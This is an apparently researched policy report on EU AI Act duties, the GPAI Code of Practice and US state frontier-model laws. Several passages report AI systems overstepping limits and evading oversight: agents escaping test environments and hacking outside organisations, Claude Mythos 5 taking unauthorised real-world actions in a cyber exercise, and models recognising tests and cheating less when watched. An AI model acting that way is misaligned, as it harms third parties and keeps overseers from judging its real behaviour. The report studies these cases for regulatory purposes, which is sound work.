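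A system already on the market when its duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The 2026 regulation clarifies that this exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring software on 30 November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years without an Article 9 risk assessment. A competitor that launches the same kind of software a week later must comply in full.

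The exemption can be criticised for rewarding companies that launch early. It may also discourage improvements, because a developer that redesigns its software to remove a bias could lose the exemption. In its defence, few AI products stay the same for long, and privacy and discrimination law still apply to old systems. But companies will have a reason to argue that each update is minor, and the authorities may not have the file they would need to prove otherwise. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but no such deadline applies to systems used by private employers and banks.

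### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use an Annex III system, because the developer's file can't describe every place where customers will use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

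A city council that uses software to rank job applicants must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a supermarket using the same software does not have to. This is a large gap in protection at work, because applicants face the same risk of unfair rejection from either employer.

A bank that scores loan applications would have to cover six subjects.

| Required content | What the bank might write |
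|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The software scores personal loan applications; a loan officer decides |
| How long and how often | Three years, about 4,000 applications a month |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, and relatives who depend on the loan |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Recent migrants may score badly because they have short credit histories |
| How people will oversee it | The officer can ask for payslips and overrule the score |
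| What happens if harm occurs | A complaints team reviews the case; a manager can suspend the software |

Much of this overlaps with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Since July 2026 the act has expressly allowed a deployer to copy in or refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA. The bank might reuse the DPIA's description of applicants and their data, but it would need to add anything missing, such as how often it will use the software.

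The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of a FRIA's results using a template from the AI Office, whereas a DPIA doesn't routinely go to the authorities. The template is still a draft, and the European Commission asks for comments on it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Public bodies must also put a summary of their findings in the EU database, but banks and insurers don't have to publish anything.

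The penalty for skipping a FRIA is less certain. The act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover includes the deployer's general duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA under Article 27. National governments have to set the penalty, so it could be much heavier in one country than in another.

### Automated compliance checkers

Small companies that can't afford a lawyer may turn to free online tools that are supposed to check whether an AI system complies with the act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

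Most of the tools can help a company classify its system. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited uses and on what counts as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and only three covered the FRIA or registration. The tools gave the least help with the duties that require the most work, partly because a questionnaire can establish what software is for but not whether its training data are good. Some of the tools were designed only to classify systems, so low coverage is not always a failure.

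The researchers also ran six invented cases, including CV-screening software and a spam filter, through eight questionnaire tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may", compared with 83% for the Commission's own checker. Some caution is reasonable, because a tool rarely has all the facts, but the reports often didn't identify which missing fact would settle the question.

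None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A chatbot built on ChatGPT classified a system as prohibited when it ran on one OpenAI model, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. In another conversation, it changed its answer after the user objected. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools could create a "false sense of compliance". A company can reasonably use these tools to find which articles to read, but an inspector has no reason to accept their results as evidence.

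### AI agents and a file written before release

AI agents plan and carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as email and databases, with little human involvement. They are hard to fit into the act's procedures because developers must describe and test a system before release, but an agent's behaviour may change afterwards.

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and arranges interviews. After a few months, the agent has stored notes on which candidates recruiters preferred, and an employer has given it access to web search. The agent starts looking up applicants' social media accounts and ranks people lower if their posts mention a disability. The technical documentation doesn't cover the searches or their effect on the rankings.

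The act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the developer decided on the changes in advance and described them in the file. It is unclear how far that exception applies to an agent that chooses its own steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

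The agent may also change because another company updates the model it runs on. The act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the agent's developer needs to comply. The 2026 regulation made breaches of that duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents. In July the EU included "Agentic AI" in the list of technologies used to define what each notified body is competent to assess, but the list contains no method for assessing it.

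*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that developers start with a complete inventory of what the agent can do, which systems and data it can reach, and whom it affects. The recruitment company could then use software outside the model to enforce a fixed list of permitted actions, which would block the agent from searching social media. It could also log every step and rerun the same 500 test applications each week. If the results for any group moved outside the limits set in the original file, the company would suspend the agent and work out whether it needed a new assessment.

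## The EU's assessment duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The model behind a recruitment agent may also be able to write malware or answer questions about viruses. The act therefore places separate duties on developers of the most capable models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which does not cover the US or China, found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models.

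### Which models carry systemic risk

Systemic risk is the act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A common approximation of training compute multiplies the model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. By this method, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data takes about 4.2 × 10^24, which is below it. American state laws on frontier models use a threshold ten times higher.

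A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

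The number of operations is easy to check before release but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a July 2025 statement, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

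### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, describes the assessments in detail. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, provides the full text on its page *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the code writes a standing policy for managing systemic risk, called a framework, and applies it to each model. The company runs light tests at set points during development and a full assessment before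 release.

Every signatory must assess four risks.

| Risk | What the developer considers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether the model makes an attack much easier or much more damaging |
| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model |
| Cyberattack | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on a power grid |
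| Harmful manipulation | Whether someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Besides the four named risks, the developer must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Bias is not one of the four, but if thousands of employers screened applicants with the same model, its developer might well have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. The developer makes the initial judgment.

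### From a test result to a risk estimate

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could occur. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and then tests the model using methods such as question sets, red teaming and uplift studies. Some testing must be open-ended so that the developer can discover unexpected behaviour.

A developer needs more than a test score to estimate risk. Suppose novices with access to a model complete 40% of the steps in a difficult laboratory procedure, compared with 25% without it. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, the developer also has to consider how many people might try, what materials they would need and how often the safeguards would stop them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as an advance on the usual practice of comparing test results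 with a capability threshold.

The estimate can be a range of probabilities and damages, or a single word such as "moderate". The UK regulator criticised Snap for giving single-word ratings without reasons. A signatory to the code can also use a single-word rating, but it must justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable.

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier would require. The code does not set the tiers, so two companies could define them differently.

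The developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. In the laboratory example, suppose the next tier begins when novices complete 50% of the steps. The model's result was 40%, but if the testers think a more skilled team could get another 15 percentage points out of the model, the developer should act as though it had reached the tier. The code gives no formula for the margin, and a company eager to launch has an incentive to choose a small one.

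Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and releasing it first to vetted customers. The developer must also protect the model from theft, unless it is less capable than a model anyone can already download.

A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using its model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

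### The Model Report

The developer sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It includes the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. It describes how the developer expects to develop the model over the next six months.

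The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

The public sees less. Companies commit to publishing summaries "as necessary", which gives them some room to decide, although AI Frontiers describes publication as mandatory.

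Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems, plus a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of the company's control.

### Outside evaluators and people inside the company

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. It doesn't need them if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through an adequate assessment. It also doesn't need them if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few independent AI auditors there are, but signatories could benefit from it by not searching hard.

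After release, signatories must normally give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk inside the company into four parts:

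- A board committee or independent council oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work without running research or products.
- An internal auditor or similar party tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

A company that follows this structure, where it suits the risks, is presumed to have met that part of the commitment. The separation of responsibilities matters most when a launch is close, because the head of product should not be the only executive judging whether the product is safe. The company must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the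 commitment and provides a checklist, because the division of responsibilities was the part that most needed clarifying.

### One risk in practice: Claude Opus 4.6

Full Model Reports go to the AI Office, but developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and testing. Anthropic released one with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. The risks it covers include a model that could do AI research by itself. The code treats this as a possible source of loss of control, because such a model might improve its successors faster than people could check them.

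Anthropic's framework set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would require a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 research tasks, such as making software run faster. The model did so well on most of them that the results could no longer show it was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

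Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and released it. Because a crossing had become hard to rule out, the company also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it judged to be very low but not negligible.

Writing the extra report was a sensible use of a safety margin, but the survey is weak evidence. The opinions of 16 people who work for the developer cannot replace a test, and an outsider would struggle to repeat the survey.

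Outside testing did not fill the gap. According to the system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version on 24 January, less than two weeks before the launch. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test, that Apollo did not think it had learned much about how the model would behave outside tests.

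### Who signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No large Chinese developer was on the original list of signatories.

The duties in Article 55 also apply to providers that do not sign the code. These providers must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the code and explain the differences, and say that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. In practice, the code is likely to serve as the benchmark for them too.

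Signing the Code of Practice does not prove compliance, since a company still has to do what it promised. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

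The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer in which, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), agents hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story.

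By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the act covers an agent that breaks out during pre-release testing and attacks a real company. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the act's reach. One difficulty is that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, yet Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from development. If the exclusion prevails, such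 an incident might fall outside the duty. The code does cover development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

Besides asking developers questions, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to use these powers. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

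That would take specialist staff. The experts who led the safety chapter's drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no rules to enforce, had recruited leading specialists by paying more and hiring faster.

### When a model recognises the test

An assessment is useful only if a model behaves in tests much as it does in ordinary use. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately performing badly, or it might act more honestly and cooperatively than it otherwise would. In either case, it could be placed in too low a tier.

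UK AISI tests advanced models before their release. On 2 December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

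A model can wonder whether it is in a test and then carry on as usual, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved better in 96% of the runs. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect by examining the model's internal activity. Its investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little information about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

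A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

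Suppose a developer accepts a model that cheats in no more than 10% of attempts. If the developer's test resembles the version with the extra line, the model would cheat in 7% of attempts and pass, even though it cheats in 34% of attempts without that line. A safety margin of a few percentage points would not cover that 27-point difference.

Evaluators often look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models it had tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can do so much unwritten reasoning might recognise a test without showing it in the text. In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill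 and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening faster than they had expected. Monitoring still works best when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

A model can also do damage when it mistakes real systems for part of a test. In an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

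AISI researchers later recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have recognised the test.

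Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings. With it, they could look for awareness that the model does not express, or alter the internal activity associated with that awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The code's provision on free access after release covers the model's written reasoning, where available, but does not specifically mention internal activity.

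The code requires a developer to update its Model Report if new developments seriously undermine its earlier tests. A developer that found its model behaved much worse when the model detected no signs of a test would therefore have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable, even if the model had not changed.

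## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states require developers of the largest AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The state laws impose no such condition unless a developer writes one into its own policy.

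The laws share so much text that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same core template.

### Which developers the laws cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. By the approximation in the previous section, a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the state laws cover it. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes about 4.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

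A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that threshold, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company is a large frontier developer.

| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
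|---|---|---|
| Basic report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking these duties | No | Yes |

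The last row shows a weakness. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident, but the penalty clauses don't mention companies of its size. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged in the law's findings that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

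### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition is the same in all three states. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a database of AI laws, reproduces the original. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

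- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

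The wording leaves out some serious harms. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a power company's network, and a gang member approves each step of an attack that causes $3 billion in damage. The attack may not fit the second item on the list because a person is supervising the model. The EU's Code of Practice covers cyberattacks whether or not a person directs them. The single-incident rule could also exclude a $1.2 billion fraud in which criminals used a model to steal $60,000 from each of 20,000 people, because it would be hard to call that one incident.

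These laws do not cover privacy or bias. SB 53 does not require a developer to assess the risk that its model will reveal the medical records of ten million people, or that it will reject qualified women when thousands of employers use it to screen applicants. Other laws may still apply, including California's privacy rules.

### What developers publish and what they report privately

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether a model has reached them and chooses safeguards. It also covers the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, the response to incidents and internal governance. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and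 the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

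The laws also apply to models that a company uses only internally. A company may use a model to write code or run experiments for months before any customer sees it, and the model could evade the company's control in that time. Large developers must therefore send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state laws are clearer about internal use than the EU's AI Act, because lawyers dispute how far the Act covers a model before it goes on the market.

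### Where the three laws differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
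| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In each state, the attorney general goes to court to recover the penalties. The laws do not give individuals a right to sue.

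The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the current law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment reported at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had already agreed to changes, and the March amendments replaced the text with one based on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and release reports required by the two states identical.

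The New York and California laws differ slightly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while California's law omits those words. In New York, a developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to tell the state in writing what reasonable schedule it has chosen.

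New York's new office can also write rules, including extra reporting and publication requirements. Governor Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch requirement goes well beyond reporting, so it would probably need a new law.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

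New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to a narrow set of events. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
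- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

If foreign spies copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, none of the three laws would require the company to report the theft. This gap is surprising because a thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it for years.

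The break-ins of summer 2026, such as the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, would also be hard to fit into the definition. Without an injury or catastrophic damage, only the fourth kind of incident could apply, and only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

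### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which covers the framework, the release reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. For example, if the framework requires a test for biological weapons risks before each release, the auditor would look for the test results and their dates. The audit does not directly cover incident reporting because that duty is in a different section.

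Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient, as do Canada's peer reviewers.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the company's premises and take no copies. In its report, the auditor states whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, but the law gives it no clear right to see the unredacted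 report. This is odd because the law already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests.

It is doubtful whether enough qualified auditors exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has no agreed standards yet. They must also have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Many of these specialists work for the developers, and others for small testing groups that may depend on the developers for access.

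An accounting firm could solve part of the problem by hiring such a group as a subcontractor, which the law allows. Checking whether a company followed its own written policy is also easier than judging whether a model is safe, and ordinary auditors do similar work in banks. So a basic compliance audit is probably achievable by 2028, though a technically demanding one may not be. Unlike the EU's code, the Illinois law makes no exception for developers that can't find a qualified auditor, and they can be fined for not having an audit.

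An early version of New York's bill contained a similar audit requirement. Legislators dropped it, and the amended RAISE Act has no audit.

### Thresholds that developers choose themselves

Critics mainly object that these laws hold developers to thresholds the developers wrote. Suppose a company commits in its framework to adding strict safeguards once novices using its model can complete 50% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure. With its new model, novices complete 53%. If the company releases the model without the safeguards, it breaks the law. But it could raise the threshold to 60%, release the model, and publish the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days of making it. An Illinois auditor who compared the release with the revised framework would find that the company had complied.

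The laws may discourage precise promises. Lawyers who want to avoid a penalty will prefer a promise of "appropriate safeguards for advanced capabilities" to a commitment to a 50% threshold, because a company can almost never clearly break the vaguer promise. New York's regulator has more grounds to object to such wording than California's, because New York requires developers to describe the framework "in detail".

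Defenders of the laws reply that governments could not write better thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic's own research tests are good evidence of this, since Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of them by early 2026. A statute that had adopted those tests two years earlier would already have been out of date.

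Publication also puts some pressure on companies to keep their safety promises. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claimed to do, which puts competitors under the same rules. Before the law, a company could abandon a safety promise when a competitor got ahead, perhaps without anyone knowing. Now it has to publish the change and give a reason, so journalists, customers and rivals can compare the two versions. It also risks a penalty if it misleads the public about what it is doing.

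But this defence only supports leaving numbers out of the law. The states could still have included a test of whether the safeguards are good enough. The EU's code combines tiers that companies define themselves with a test of acceptable risk. Colorado's repealed act used a standard of reasonable care. New York's legislature passed a limit on dangerous releases but later dropped it.

The objection is right about the thresholds, but the laws are still useful. Regulators can use them against a company that lies about its safety work or ignores its own policy, though not against one that honestly follows a weak policy. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes this more favourably, saying that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about whether companies can show publicly that they have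 considered the risks.

Small penalties weaken the laws further. A first fine of $1 million is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the company's own framework as evidence, would probably worry its executives more than the $1 million fine.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state policies and complained of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The complaint about paperwork is weak because the companies covered are large and most already had frameworks and system cards. The criticism has more merit for incident reports, because a company has to decide within days whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

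### Compliance and enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. Anyone can read the frameworks and release reports companies have published under it, but the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, using only anonymised totals. If few companies report incidents, the totals may not be very informative, because readers won't know whether the other companies had no incidents or interpreted the definition narrowly.

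*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices about how its agencies do this work will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

New York's oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), made its first full-time hire in September. On 10 November it opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected, although neither the law nor the state's announcement lists any companies.

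Registration solves a problem that New York City still has with its bias audits, where nobody knows which employers use the software. New York State will publish a list of the developers that have filed. A developer that operates a frontier model there without a current filing can owe $1,000 a day. Large developers also share the cost of running the office, so it does not depend entirely on the state budget.

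On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that the state could also pool its information with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use to exchange confidential records. This would help most with incidents that look minor in one state's files but form a pattern across several.

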